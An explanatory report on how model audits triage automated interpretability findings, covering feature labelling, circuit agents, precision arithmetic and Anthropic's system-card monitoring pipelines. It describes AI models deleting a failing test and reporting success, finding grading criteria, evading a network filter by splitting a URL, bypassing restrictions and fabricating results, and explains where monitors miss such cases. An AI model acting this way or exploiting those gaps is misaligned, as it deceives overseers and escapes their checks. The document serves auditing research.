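# Allocating scarce human review across thousands of automated interpretability findings

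## What do automated interpretability pipelines produce, and why can people not check it all?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model. A language model such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemma converts text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, the last of which predicts the next word. Developers design the training procedure but do not write the computations it produces, and a person can learn little by looking at the numbers directly. In early work, researchers mostly picked out single parts of a network by hand and reported what seemed to activate them. Software now does much of this work. It splits a model's internal activity into parts, describes each part in words and proposes explanations of how the parts produce behaviour.

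A chain of such programs is an automated interpretability pipeline, and each claim it produces about a model's internals is a finding. A finding stays a candidate until someone confirms it. This matters in a model audit, a systematic investigation of whether a model has concerning behaviours or goals, usually done before release. An audit has a limited number of expert hours (its review budget), while a pipeline can produce hundreds of thousands of candidates. How serious this mismatch is depends on what the candidates are and how long each takes to check.

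### Features and their labels

Many pipelines start with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-describes the activity at one point in a language model using a much larger set of units, called features. Researchers use features instead of neurons because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor unit for an explanation. Each feature is a direction in the model's internal activity and ideally responds to one recognisable concept.

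The autoencoder has two halves. The encoder takes the list of numbers h from the model and works out a strength z for every feature, with most strengths coming out at zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild h by adding up the feature directions d, each multiplied by its strength:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here b is a constant offset and m is the number of features in the "dictionary". In the standard version, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out as part of a survey of the field, training minimises this quantity:

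(squared error of the rebuilt h) + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The error term trains the autoencoder to copy its input accurately. The other term penalizes every active feature, so spreading the information over the whole dictionary increases the loss, and λ sets the size of the penalty. After training, a few features account for any given piece of text.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model of the time, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token (a word or part of a word). One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to abstract matters such as security flaws in code, sycophancy or deception. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never activated on a sample of 10 million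 tokens, which left nearly 12 million that did.

The autoencoder does not name its features. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, described a way to generate names with a language model. The pipeline collects passages on which a feature was active, marks the words that activated it, and prompts the language model to describe what the marked words have in common. That description is the feature's automated label. In one of the group's examples the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so a sensible label would be something like "English idioms".

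Labels can be too broad or too narrow. If a feature is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word stop" is too broad and "stop after don't" is too narrow. Pipelines therefore usually add a scoring step, in which a language model receives the label and a mix of passages and predicts which passages activate the feature.

### Circuits, and agents that run experiments

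A label describes what a feature responds to, but not what the model does with it. To learn that, researchers look for circuits. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) defines a circuit as the part of a model's computation that remains after discarding everything irrelevant to a given output. In practice, a program draws an attribution graph, which maps the features active on one prompt and their estimated influence on each other and on the output. A person or a language model then sorts the features into named groups.

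Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a well-known example. Researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found features for Texas between the question and the answer "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the output changed to "Sacramento", which suggests that Claude was not simply reproducing a memorised answer. In a causal test like this one, researchers change an internal component and measure whether behaviour changes as the finding predicts.

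Most labelling pipelines start from a feature that somebody has already picked. Newer systems leave the search for features to AI agents, which are language models that can run code and choose their next step. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built one in which an agent writes sets of prompts on different topics and looks for features that are reliably more active on one set than on the others. Another agent then drafts several competing descriptions of a feature. For each description, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them all through the model, scores the result on seven measures and revises the wording.

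*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a narrower task. Each agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese, and must find the one feature among 131,072 that best represents it. The agent can submit up to 64 texts of its own at a time and see which features they activate. For example, English text about Portuguese reveals which features respond to the topic rather than the language.

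*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more ambitious pipelines, in which agents carry out whole studies, from hypothesis to experiment to verification, while people set the objective and the criteria. One resulting claim is that Pythia-1B, a small open model, relies largely on a single attention head, a component that moves information between words, to answer questions about what another person believes when that belief is false. Switching the head off cut accuracy on such questions from 86% to 34% but barely affected the model's general ability to predict text.

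### What it takes to check a finding

An audit reviewer can encounter three kinds of finding: a labelled feature, a claimed circuit or other mechanism, and a transcript that a pipeline flagged because of the model's internal activity.

Templeton and colleagues try to establish that a labelled feature's concept is reliably present whenever the feature is active, and that changing the feature's strength has a relevant effect on the model's behaviour. A reviewer can approach the first point by reading passages, including those that activate the feature only weakly. The second needs an experiment, usually steering, which adds the feature's direction to the model's activity while it writes. Reading passages sometimes doesn't reveal what a feature does. EleutherAI found a feature that was active on assorted function words and punctuation marks, and its role was clear only from the words it made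 more likely ("she", "her", "herself").

Circuits take more work to review. According to *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, 2025), the graphs offer hypotheses that still need to be tested with intervention experiments. Each graph also covers a single prompt, so it can show how a model computes 57 + 39 without showing how the model adds in general. A reviewer therefore has to check the names of the groups, run the causal test, and find out whether the same mechanism operates on other prompts, which is normally what an audit is meant to establish. The causal test also needs a comparison. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) suppressed the features labelled for one US state and amplified those for another, then did the same with an equal number of random features from the same layers. The labelled features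 redirected the answer in 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, while the random ones did so in 0.7%.

A reviewer given a flagged transcript reads a record of a conversation or task and judges whether the behaviour is a problem and whether the internal signal means what its label suggests. The signal can reveal something that the text doesn't. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, the written answer described a calculation, but they found no internal evidence of one. A signal can also have an innocent explanation. For example, a deception feature could well be active while a model summarises a spy novel. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the mere existence of such a feature, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

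### Cheap candidates, expensive hours

EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2, a small, old model, would cost about $1,300 with an open model or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with around $200,000 using earlier methods. These prices are out of date, but even then the new method cost less than a cent per label.

For circuits, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, estimate that automatically sorting and naming the features in one graph costs 5 to 60 cents, depending on its size, and that the same job takes a researcher one to two hours. Birardi and Paulo report that an experienced person needs about two hours per prompt, and Anthropic wrote of "a few hours" even for prompts of a few dozen words. These time estimates are not fully independent, because both papers take theirs from publications led by Jack Lindsey of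 Anthropic. They also cover only reading a graph. A full review, with causal tests on further prompts, would presumably take longer.

| Finding | Automated cost | Published human time |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled feature | About 0.1 to 0.6 cents (EleutherAI, 2024 prices) | No figure appears to exist |
| Circuit for one prompt | 5 to 60 cents (Patel and colleagues) | One to two hours, without further tests |
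| Flagged transcript | No figure appears to exist | No figure appears to exist |

Without a measured time for checking a label, we can assume one minute, a deliberately low guess. At that rate, a person would need about 2,200 hours, or more than a year of full-time work, to check the 131,072 features that Tan and colleagues use, and that dictionary covers only one layer of one mid-sized model. Birardi and Paulo use a public dictionary of about 2.5 million features across the 26 layers of a smaller model, which would take about 20 years to check. A steering experiment would take far longer than a minute.

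People or software must therefore select which findings to review. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando call knowing where to look a central bottleneck, and the automated screening step in their own system keeps only 0.2% to 4.0% of the initial candidates. Patel and colleagues generated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had a language model rate each graph for interest, and read the top 10, of which they judged two interesting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model completed the phrase "the North" with "Fork", although the prompt had not mentioned water. The experiment did not measure how many of the other 990 graphs were just as interesting.

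### Base rate, precision and recall

The base rate is the share of all candidates that are real and important. Recall is the share of the real ones that a filter of this kind flags, and precision is the share of flagged candidates that are real.

Take 10,000 candidates, of which 100 are real, so that the base rate is 1%. A filter catches 90% of the real ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore flags 90 real findings and 495 false ones (5% of 9,900), or 585 in all. Precision is 90 out of 585, about 15%. In general, with base rate b, recall r and a false-flag rate f:

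precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

When a filter correctly rejects 19 out of 20 false candidates, more than five in six of its flags can still be wrong, because false candidates far outnumber real ones. At two hours per finding, reviewers would spend 1,170 hours on the flagged findings, 990 of them on false leads. Raising recall to 100% increases precision to only 17%, while cutting the false-flag rate from 5% to 1% instead increases it to 48%. The base rate matters just as much. With 10 real findings among the 10,000 instead of 100, the original filter's precision drops below 2%.

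Ten real findings also remain among the 9,415 candidates that the filter did not flag. We know this only because the example specifies which candidates are real. An actual audit team does not know that, or its base rate. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a January 2026 research agenda from the University of Oxford, Barez points out that interpretability claims have no systematic ground truth. Researchers rely on whether an explanation seems reasonable, consistency checks and a limited number of experiments that switch components off.

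### How an audit differs from research

Barez's agenda is a proposal for connecting automated interpretability to auditing, not a working system. It lays out eight research questions in sequence. A system would generate hypotheses about why a model behaved as it did, locate the components responsible, test the hypotheses and explain the result in the expert's own terms. It would then correct the fault, verify the correction, watch for false explanations and stay reliable over time. In the running example, a doctor doubts a model's advice against surgery. A component might be detecting the patient's age or medical risk, and giving the model a young patient with many risk factors and an old one with few would help show which. Barez would judge an explanation by whether and how quickly it helps the expert catch the model's errors, and by how often it leads the expert to reject a correct answer.

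Barez proposes ranking hypotheses by how probable and how easy to test they are. This is sensible for a researcher who wants to understand a behaviour, but it leaves out the stakes, which matter to an auditor. A hidden goal in a model may be improbable and hard to test, so it would rank near the bottom, even though missing it could do far more harm than missing a hundred quirks of grammar. The survey by Barez and colleagues describes a process closer to an auditor's priorities, in which software produces a ranked queue, people review and adjust it, and human investigators concentrate on features with safety-relevant descriptions. That rule depends on the descriptions, so a dangerous feature with a harmless description would not reach anyone.

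An audit team also has to report before a release decision, with whatever it has confirmed by then, so each hour spent on one finding leaves less time for the others. A research group, by contrast, can follow one circuit for months and publish when it is ready.

Leaving 990 graphs unread does not weaken Patel and colleagues' claim, which concerns the two they present. An audit report, however, makes a claim about the whole model, and a reader may treat the omission of a risk as evidence that the risk is absent. Barez and colleagues want regulators to treat automated hypotheses as weak evidence, separate from findings that have passed human or causal checks. They also ask for estimated error rates alongside all automated findings and a clear definition of what a pipeline can reliably assess. To follow this advice, an audit team that read 500 of 100,000 findings would report both numbers, explain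 how it chose the 500, and estimate what the other 99,500 may contain.

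## How do today's model audits choose which findings a person reads?

Anthropic explains some of its choices in system cards, its reports on a new model's abilities and risks. One example is section 4.5.2 of the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026 but did not release to the public. The section describes a pipeline that searches training transcripts for warning signs in the model's internal activity and passes some of them to people.

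The transcripts come from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and a program called a grader scores the results. Models sometimes learn reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Anthropic calls behaviour during this stage the most abundant source of data on a new model, which makes it a natural place to look for problems before release.

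The pipeline has six steps:

1. Find features that match a list of worrying concepts.
2. Flag the transcripts on which one of these features is unusually active.
3. Have Claude sort the flagged transcripts into clusters.
4. Remove clusters in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason.
5. Filter the remaining clusters for notable or concerning behaviour.
6. Have people review the most concerning clusters.

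Each step can lose real findings, and the losses compound. If each of the first five steps kept 90% of the real findings that reached it, only 59% would remain for people to choose from at the sixth step. Anthropic does not estimate the actual losses, but its system cards contain some evidence about where they occur.

### From concepts to flags

The list of concepts included reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception, distress and evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested). Software built sets of contrasting texts for each concept, and researchers used these to find the matching features. They also added features they had noticed while studying individual transcripts.

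This step misses any mechanism that the autoencoder has no feature for. In one training episode, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. Researchers examined the episode with an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. The descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens, although Mythos Preview never mentioned grading in its text. The researchers found no autoencoder feature for awareness of a grader and suspect their dictionary was too small to contain one. A pipeline that relies on such features could not have flagged the episode for grader awareness, although a feature for knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion.

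The list can also omit concepts that matter. Anthropic found that internal signals of positive emotion rose before an earlier version of Mythos Preview took destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Strengthening those signals made the actions more likely, while strengthening signals of negative emotion made them less likely. An auditor listing worrying concepts would probably include distress but not positive emotion.

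At the second step, the pipeline records each feature's highest strength in a transcript and flags the transcript if this maximum is in the 99th percentile of a reference sample, called the calibration set. This threshold makes the workload predictable. If new transcripts resemble the calibration set, each feature flags about 1% of them, or 3,000 out of 300,000, whether or not the model has done anything wrong. The total depends on the number of features. If 50 features were active independently, about 39% of transcripts would receive at least one flag (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Related features tend to be active together, so the true share would be lower, but Anthropic does not say how many features it used.

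A threshold of this kind can miss a common problem. Suppose 3% of the calibration transcripts contain reward hacking and the relevant feature is more active on these than on all the others. The threshold would then fall among the reward-hacking transcripts, and two thirds of similar cases would go unflagged.

Using the maximum also makes long transcripts more likely to be flagged, because each token is another chance to cross the threshold. If a harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing it, a transcript of 1,000 tokens has a 1% chance of a false flag and one of 50,000 tokens has a 39% chance. But a feature that is moderately active throughout a transcript may never reach the threshold.

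### From clusters to readers

Clustering saves reviewers a lot of reading. If a thousand flagged transcripts show the same quirk, a reviewer can read just a few of them. But Anthropic removes whole clusters, so a serious transcript may be removed if it ends up in a cluster of harmless ones.

It removes them when, for example, the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character expresses it. Some step like this is necessary, but it could discard a real case in which the model both reads about something and does it. A model might read a file that describes a way around a security check and then use the method, and the feature would be active both times. If the transcript's summary emphasised the reading, this step would remove the misuse along with the rest of the cluster.

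The filter for concerning behaviour probably removes cases where the transcript looks ordinary, which are the cases where internal evidence is most useful. Anthropic does not say whether people or Claude did this filtering. At the last step, reviewers do not read the clusters just below the cut-off, and the cut-off presumably depends on how much time they have.

### What the pipeline found

Anthropic describes three of the episodes that the pipeline surfaced:

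- Mythos Preview searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored, and found the grading criteria. A feature for "strategic manipulation" was active during the search.
- The model could not complete a browser task with the tools it had, so it opened the computer's application finder and used it to run commands directly. Features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security were active.
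- A code change required deleting files, but a bug had left the model without a deletion tool. It emptied the files instead, while a feature for guilt over moral wrongdoing was active.

A careful reader could have spotted the first two examples from the text alone. The internal signal matters more in the third, where emptying the files was a valid solution and looks like a sensible workaround. Anthropic worries that rewarding a model for something it represents as wrong could teach it to ignore restrictions elsewhere. The company chose these examples from many more, so they can't be used to estimate the pipeline's precision.

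Anthropic also reviewed training transcripts without using internal signals. It sampled several hundred thousand of them and had Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, summarise each one and rate how surprising or concerning it was. Several researchers then reviewed the summaries and related transcripts. The most notable finding was that the model sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that made its task easier. It attempted this in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%.

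At rates this low, some automated selection is unavoidable. A person who read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts would see 0.3 successful cases on average, with about a 26% chance of seeing any. A random sample of 300,000 would contain about 30. Section 4.5.2 does not compare the episodes found from text with those found from internal activity, so it does not show how much the second method adds.

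Even a broad search can miss serious problems when the deadline is short. Before allowing wide internal use of an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave a team 24 hours to look for serious misalignment. The team ran about a dozen kinds of test in parallel, found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most concerning behaviours appeared only later, when staff used the model under monitoring, and the company eventually counted a few dozen significant incidents. Anthropic's review found that many of the worst behaviours were rare, that its automated tester could not easily imitate very long tasks, and that the deadline had encouraged the team to focus on the most blatant failures.

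### Ranking features by how much they changed

Anthropic had used a different method seven months earlier. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) on Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers did not begin with a list of concepts. They compared the finished model with a snapshot from early in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and looked for the features whose activity had increased most. For each feature and each set of prompts, they calculated:

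change = (average strength in the final model) − (average strength in the early snapshot)

They then published the ten features with the largest increases on each of six datasets. Four datasets tested for misaligned behaviour: synthetic "honeypots", which tempt the model to do something wrong, and scenarios about blackmail, research sabotage and financial crime. The other two covered sycophancy and ordinary chat. The table has 60 entries, from a dictionary that seems to contain more than a million features, judging by their ID numbers.

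A language model wrote most of the labels, and people overwrote some. The overwritten labels account for 13 of the 60 entries but only five distinct features: fake or suspicious content, machine-generated text, fictional content, sexual roleplay, and rationalism and AI safety. All 13 are in the columns for the four misalignment datasets. They are weak evidence of how often the automated labels were wrong, because researchers relabelled only selected features that interested them, and the table does not include the original labels.

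Many of the other entries concern formatting, such as "Colons after JSON field names in schemas". A large change doesn't by itself show that a feature is important, so people had to pick out the meaningful entries. They already had some evidence of what to look for, because Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that a scenario looked like a test. Features for fakeness and fiction had also grown more active on the misalignment datasets, which suggested that the model was recognising tests internally too. Researchers selected four of the five relabelled features for experiments, leaving out sexual roleplay, although it had the largest increase of any feature on the financial-crime dataset.

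The experiments used steering in reverse, subtracting a feature's direction from the model's activity while it ran. Anthropic tested the four features, six more that seemed related to fiction or simulation, and four directions built from pairs of contrasting prompts. On 100 honeypot prompts, the unmodified model mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less often. Suppressing some also led to misaligned actions on up to 8% or 9% of prompts.

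A strong enough disturbance might make any model behave badly, so the researchers repeated the experiment with ten random features scaled to the same size. These reduced talk of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions. An increase from 0 to 1 in 100 could easily be chance, but an increase to 8 or 9 is hard to attribute to chance when all ten random features produced none. The effect varied with the scenario, with misaligned actions rising to a few percent on 50 research-sabotage prompts and staying at zero on the financial-crime ones. Without any steering, the four original features were only slightly better than chance at predicting which of an earlier snapshot's responses would be misaligned.

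This review was more complete than reading a label, since it ended in a causal test with a control, but it covered very few features. Ranking by change can also miss dangerous mechanisms, because one that was already present in the early snapshot and did not grow would rank low. This is a realistic concern, since Anthropic later found that many of Mythos Preview's overly aggressive behaviours were present before post-training began. Averaging over tokens has the opposite weakness to using the maximum, because a feature that is highly active at one decisive moment in a long transcript barely affects the average.

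### How later audits changed the order

In June 2026, Anthropic expanded its monitoring for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both models, researchers replaced features with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept in a model's internal activity. They ran the probes on every transcript during most of post-training, whereas the Mythos Preview pipeline had used periodic samples. Claude then clustered and filtered the highest-scoring transcripts, and people reviewed the most concerning ones.

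Probes don't depend on which features an autoencoder happens to learn, but researchers still have to decide which concepts to look for. Sometimes a probe finds the right transcript for an unexpected reason. A probe trained to detect boredom flagged a case in which the model found a finished solution in a project's history, used it, and did not mention this in its final report. A filter that kept only transcripts matching the probe's concept would have discarded this transcript.

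The audit also added an AI investigator between the flag and the human reader, a Claude model with access to a natural language autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced this tool in May. One part of it turns a model's internal activity into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activity from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, which encourages descriptions that carry information about the activity but does not require them to be true. Anthropic warns that the descriptions can contain invented details, and that they show what the model associates with a situation rather than what it is reasoning about.

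The investigator looked for places where these descriptions conflicted with the model's stated reasoning. In one case, the rules prohibited direct internet access and a filter blocked the model's first attempt. The model wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable, then split a web address into fragments to get past the filter. The tool described the fragments as a trick to bypass the filter. A reviewer can check a specific contradiction like this far more quickly than a whole transcript with a high probe score.

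The order changed again in Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Monitoring of the model's outward behaviour first flagged concerning transcripts, which then went to the investigator. Claude clustered the investigator's findings, and people reviewed the clusters. Each pattern was also rated from one to five for how much the internal evidence revealed about the model's motivations.

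Anthropic lists ten of the patterns. In one, the model knowingly made something up. For example, it claimed that a new game strategy had won "in my runs" when it couldn't run code, and the tool's descriptions referred to an invented experiment. Anthropic concluded that none of the ten indicated significant misalignment.

With this order, people spend their time on conduct that already looks suspicious and use the internal evidence to understand it. They won't see a transcript in which nothing looks wrong unless the behavioural monitor flags it by mistake, whereas the earlier order could bring up such a transcript. An audit could run both searches and divide its review hours between them.

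Anthropic ran its internal analyses of Mythos Preview on early versions of the model, and those of Mythos 5.1 on a single early snapshot. Early results leave time to correct the training, but a confirmed finding may no longer apply to the released model, so someone has to test it again.

### What the audits count

All these accounts come from one company describing its own models, and they give far more detail about method than about workload.

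| Review | Items flagged | Items people read | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 feature ranking | 60 table entries | Not given | Not given |
| Mythos Preview internal monitoring | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Mythos Preview alignment assessment as a whole | Not given | "Hundreds or thousands" of transcripts | "Many hundreds" |
| Mythos 5 internal monitoring | Not given | Not given | Not given |
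| Mythos 5.1 internal analysis | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Mythos 5.1 sandbagging check | 1 of 800 transcripts, for odd behaviour | Not given | Not given |

The last row refers to a search for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Anthropic randomly sampled 500 transcripts from biological and chemical weapons tests and 300 from cybersecurity tests, and a grader model scored them. None scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. One scored above 2 out of 10 for strange behaviour, and it contained gibberish. A reader can at least see how large this search was and how Anthropic chose the transcripts.

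The totals for Mythos Preview allow only a rough estimate of reading time. If "many hundreds" of hours means 500, and experts spent them all reading, they averaged two and a half hours per transcript for 200 transcripts, or six minutes for 5,000. The true averages would be lower, because the same hours also covered the rest of the assessment. Six minutes may be enough for a first look to decide whether a finding deserves a full review, but rarely for a causal test. Even 5,000 transcripts would be less than 2% of a training sample of 300,000.

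## How often are automated findings wrong, and can other AI systems check them?

In the audits described above, language models label features, cluster transcripts and filter the clusters before anyone reads them, so the models' mistakes affect what people see. Researchers have measured these mistakes best for automated labels and less well for agents that investigate features and circuits. No one appears to have published an error rate for flagged transcripts.

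In 2026, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 labels by hand. Delphi, EleutherAI's open-source labelling software, had written them for features of Gemma 2, a small Google model. The researchers rejected 19 of the 50, or 38%:

- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the text that activates the feature, when the feature is better explained by the words it makes the model more likely to write.
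- Three were too long or unclear to use.
- Two were factually wrong. One feature responds to tokens ending in "u", but its label was about "short substrings".

The error rate is 4% if only plainly false labels count as errors, and 32% if every failure counts except the three unclear ones. The sample is also small, so if these features are typical of their dictionary, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 52%.

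The seven features about output matter most to an auditor, who wants to know what a model is about to do. One prepares the model to write a word related to applications, but Delphi's label described only the preceding text. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of features are of this kind and that all current automated methods mislabel them.

### How detection and fuzzing scores work

Detection is the scoring step described earlier, in which a language model uses a label to predict whether a passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. A common way to combine the answers is balanced accuracy:

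balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active passages accepted + share of inactive passages rejected)

A scorer that guesses at random gets 50%, and so does one that accepts everything.

Parkhamchuk and Payne used these scores to compare three sources of labels for 27 features. Delphi writes each label after a single pass over example passages. An agent could write test sentences, steer the model and revise its label. Human interpretability experts could also test prompts and steer the model.

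| Labels written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Average of three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 83.8% |

The average includes a score based on the similarity between label and passages, on which all three did about equally well. The researchers' summary lists 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the experts' figure is a detection score and the other two are averages. The experts come last on either measure.

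The experts' labels were probably not worse. For one feature, Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The experts' label also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Another expert label held up in manual tests but scored 30.5%, well below chance. Strong activations often follow a simple pattern, while the weaker ones, more than 98% of the total, are much noisier. A label that accounts for the weaker ones needs qualifications, which seem to make the scorer, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, less accurate.

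The features themselves may also limit the scores. For features that respond mostly to a single token, the best of the three labels averaged 91.6%, compared with 76.7% for the most diffuse features. Parkhamchuk and Payne call this weak evidence of a ceiling. Each group has only five features, and better labels may exist. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both Delphi and the agent, so neither had reached a ceiling.

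Selecting for the score also discouraged the agent from experimenting. On one feature, it tested four theories, then tried 45 rewordings of the label for a 2% gain without running another experiment. It also rarely used steering, the tool meant to reveal features that are about output, because the results did not improve the score.

### When a high score means little

A scorer can also do well for reasons unrelated to the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and labels. The software that built the tests had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in each inactive passage but 1.9 in each active one. A rule that counted the marks without using the label got 96.9% balanced accuracy, while the language models that used the label got 83.8%. This rule depended on knowing how many marks the inactive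 passages carried, but a version without that information still got 90.2% on 500 new features, against 84.4% for the language models.

The language models may not have been exploiting the flaw. When Chen rebuilt the tests so that the marks revealed nothing, the counting rule fell to chance, while the one original scorer that Chen could rerun did about as well as before. But 84% is not an impressive score on a test that anyone can pass without the label. Chen also found no sign that a similar flaw changes the ranking of features, but this is weak reassurance because the same check missed a planted flaw in all 200 trials.

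Earlier studies that Chen cites found that autoencoders trained on models with random weights got scores close to those of autoencoders trained on real models. A model with random weights has learned nothing, so a good score can't establish that a feature has a role in anything a model has learned. *DECODE* (2026) notes that scores also depend on how well the autoencoder divided up the model's activity, so a low score may result from a poor feature rather than a wrong label.

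One inexpensive way to check a score is to score the same feature again with a label taken from a different feature. If the score doesn't change, it is not evidence for the original label. On passages without the flaws, Chen had a scorer predict how active a feature would be on each token. The average correlation between predicted and real activity was 0.33 with the right label and 0.01 with a wrong one.

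The other check uses the audited model itself. A language model writes new texts that fit the label, and the pipeline measures whether they activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of Neuronpedia labels that failed. Texts written to fit a label about web development instructions did not activate the feature. Another label referred to third-person singular verbs, but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. A reviewer who read only the labels would have no reason to doubt them.

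### Agents that look for features and circuits

In their test of feature search, Tan and colleagues gave ten agents 20 concepts, including clinical symptoms and tax filing, and compared each choice with a reference feature that experts had selected. Two of their scores are especially relevant to review. Selectivity measures whether a feature responds to the concept and not to similar texts:

selectivity = 100 × (2A − 1)

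Here A is the probability that a random text expressing the concept activates the feature more strongly than a random control text. The steering score measures whether strengthening the feature makes the model express the concept. A language model rates the output from 0 to 4, and the score is:

steering = 100 × (rating with the feature − comparison rating) / 4

The comparison rating is the higher of the ratings for the unmodified model and a random direction of the same size. Negative results count as zero on both scores.

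The best agent on selectivity, Kimi K3, scored 92.91, close to the experts' 98.92. The best agent on steering, Grok 4.6, scored only 31.47, compared with the experts' 57.75. These steering scores correspond to increases of about 1.3 and 2.3 points on the rating scale. Part of this gap may exist because some of the references were public presets for steering. Even so, agents are clearly better at finding features that accompany a concept than features that produce it. An audit needs features that produce the concept to explain behaviour.

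Agents also misread their own results. When Claude Opus 5 searched for a Portuguese feature, it wrote suitable comparison sentences but chose a feature that was more active on English (4.50) than on Portuguese (3.81). Strengthening that feature produced no Portuguese. GLM-5.2 submitted a feature for clinical symptoms that was highly active on a medical history containing no symptoms, and in its report it dismissed this activity as negligible. A reviewer who read the report without the measurements would have missed the error.

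The same agents sometimes did careful work. Opus 5 found a feature active on sentences about cats, tested it on "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter", and rejected it because it responded to the letters "cat". A reviewer can therefore learn more from the measurements and comparison texts than from the agent's conclusion.

Agents that analyze circuits are usually tested on whether they can reproduce published research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 this way. The agent received the components of circuits from six published analyses and had to work out what each component does. GPT-5 then compared its answers with the published ones. The agent did fairly well, using about 14 tool calls per component. But a simpler system, which gave Claude a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation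 in one pass, did about as well.

The researchers then found reasons to distrust the test. One of the circuits supplies the missing name at the end of a sentence. If the sentence mentions Mary and John and then has John giving someone a drink, for example, the missing name is Mary. Claude could list the components of this circuit from memory, including their layers and numbers, without running an experiment. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering it. The agent never mentioned recognising the task and mostly used different terms from the original paper, so its reports showed no sign of memorisation.

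The agent relied at least partly on the experimental results, not only on its memory of published circuits. When the researchers mixed scrambled data into the results, its accuracy held up until the scrambled share exceeded about 70%, then fell sharply. But an agent auditing a newly trained model would have no published circuits to remember, so scores on famous circuits may overstate how well it would do.

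The published answers can also be wrong. Researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, as a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary passages, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The original description may have been correct for the prompts those researchers used. An audit, even one done by a person, could make the same mistake if it confirms a mechanism on only a handful of prompts.

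Haklay and colleagues also propose a check that does not need a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They used this to score how well a set of groups separates heads by function, on a scale from −1 to 1. Random groups averaged between −0.28 and −0.18 across five tasks, and the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, so they contained some real structure, but less than the experts' did. Scores varied a lot between runs on the same circuit, so an audit team could use this check to decide which run to read first.

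### From useful tools to successful audits

Finding a feature or explaining a circuit is only part of an audit. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can discover a problem without being told what to look for. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty, and not to confess when asked. An investigator agent examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

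An agent that could only chat with the model succeeded in about 37% of runs. This rose to more than 50% with the best tools, which had another language model write many varied prompts, ran them all and returned the answers. Tools that examined the model's internals gave mixed results and were not the best overall, though they sometimes helped. On one group of models that opposed AI regulation, chatting never revealed the behaviour, but a list of active features included several about AI governance and regulation. The agent used these to form the right hypothesis and then tested it.

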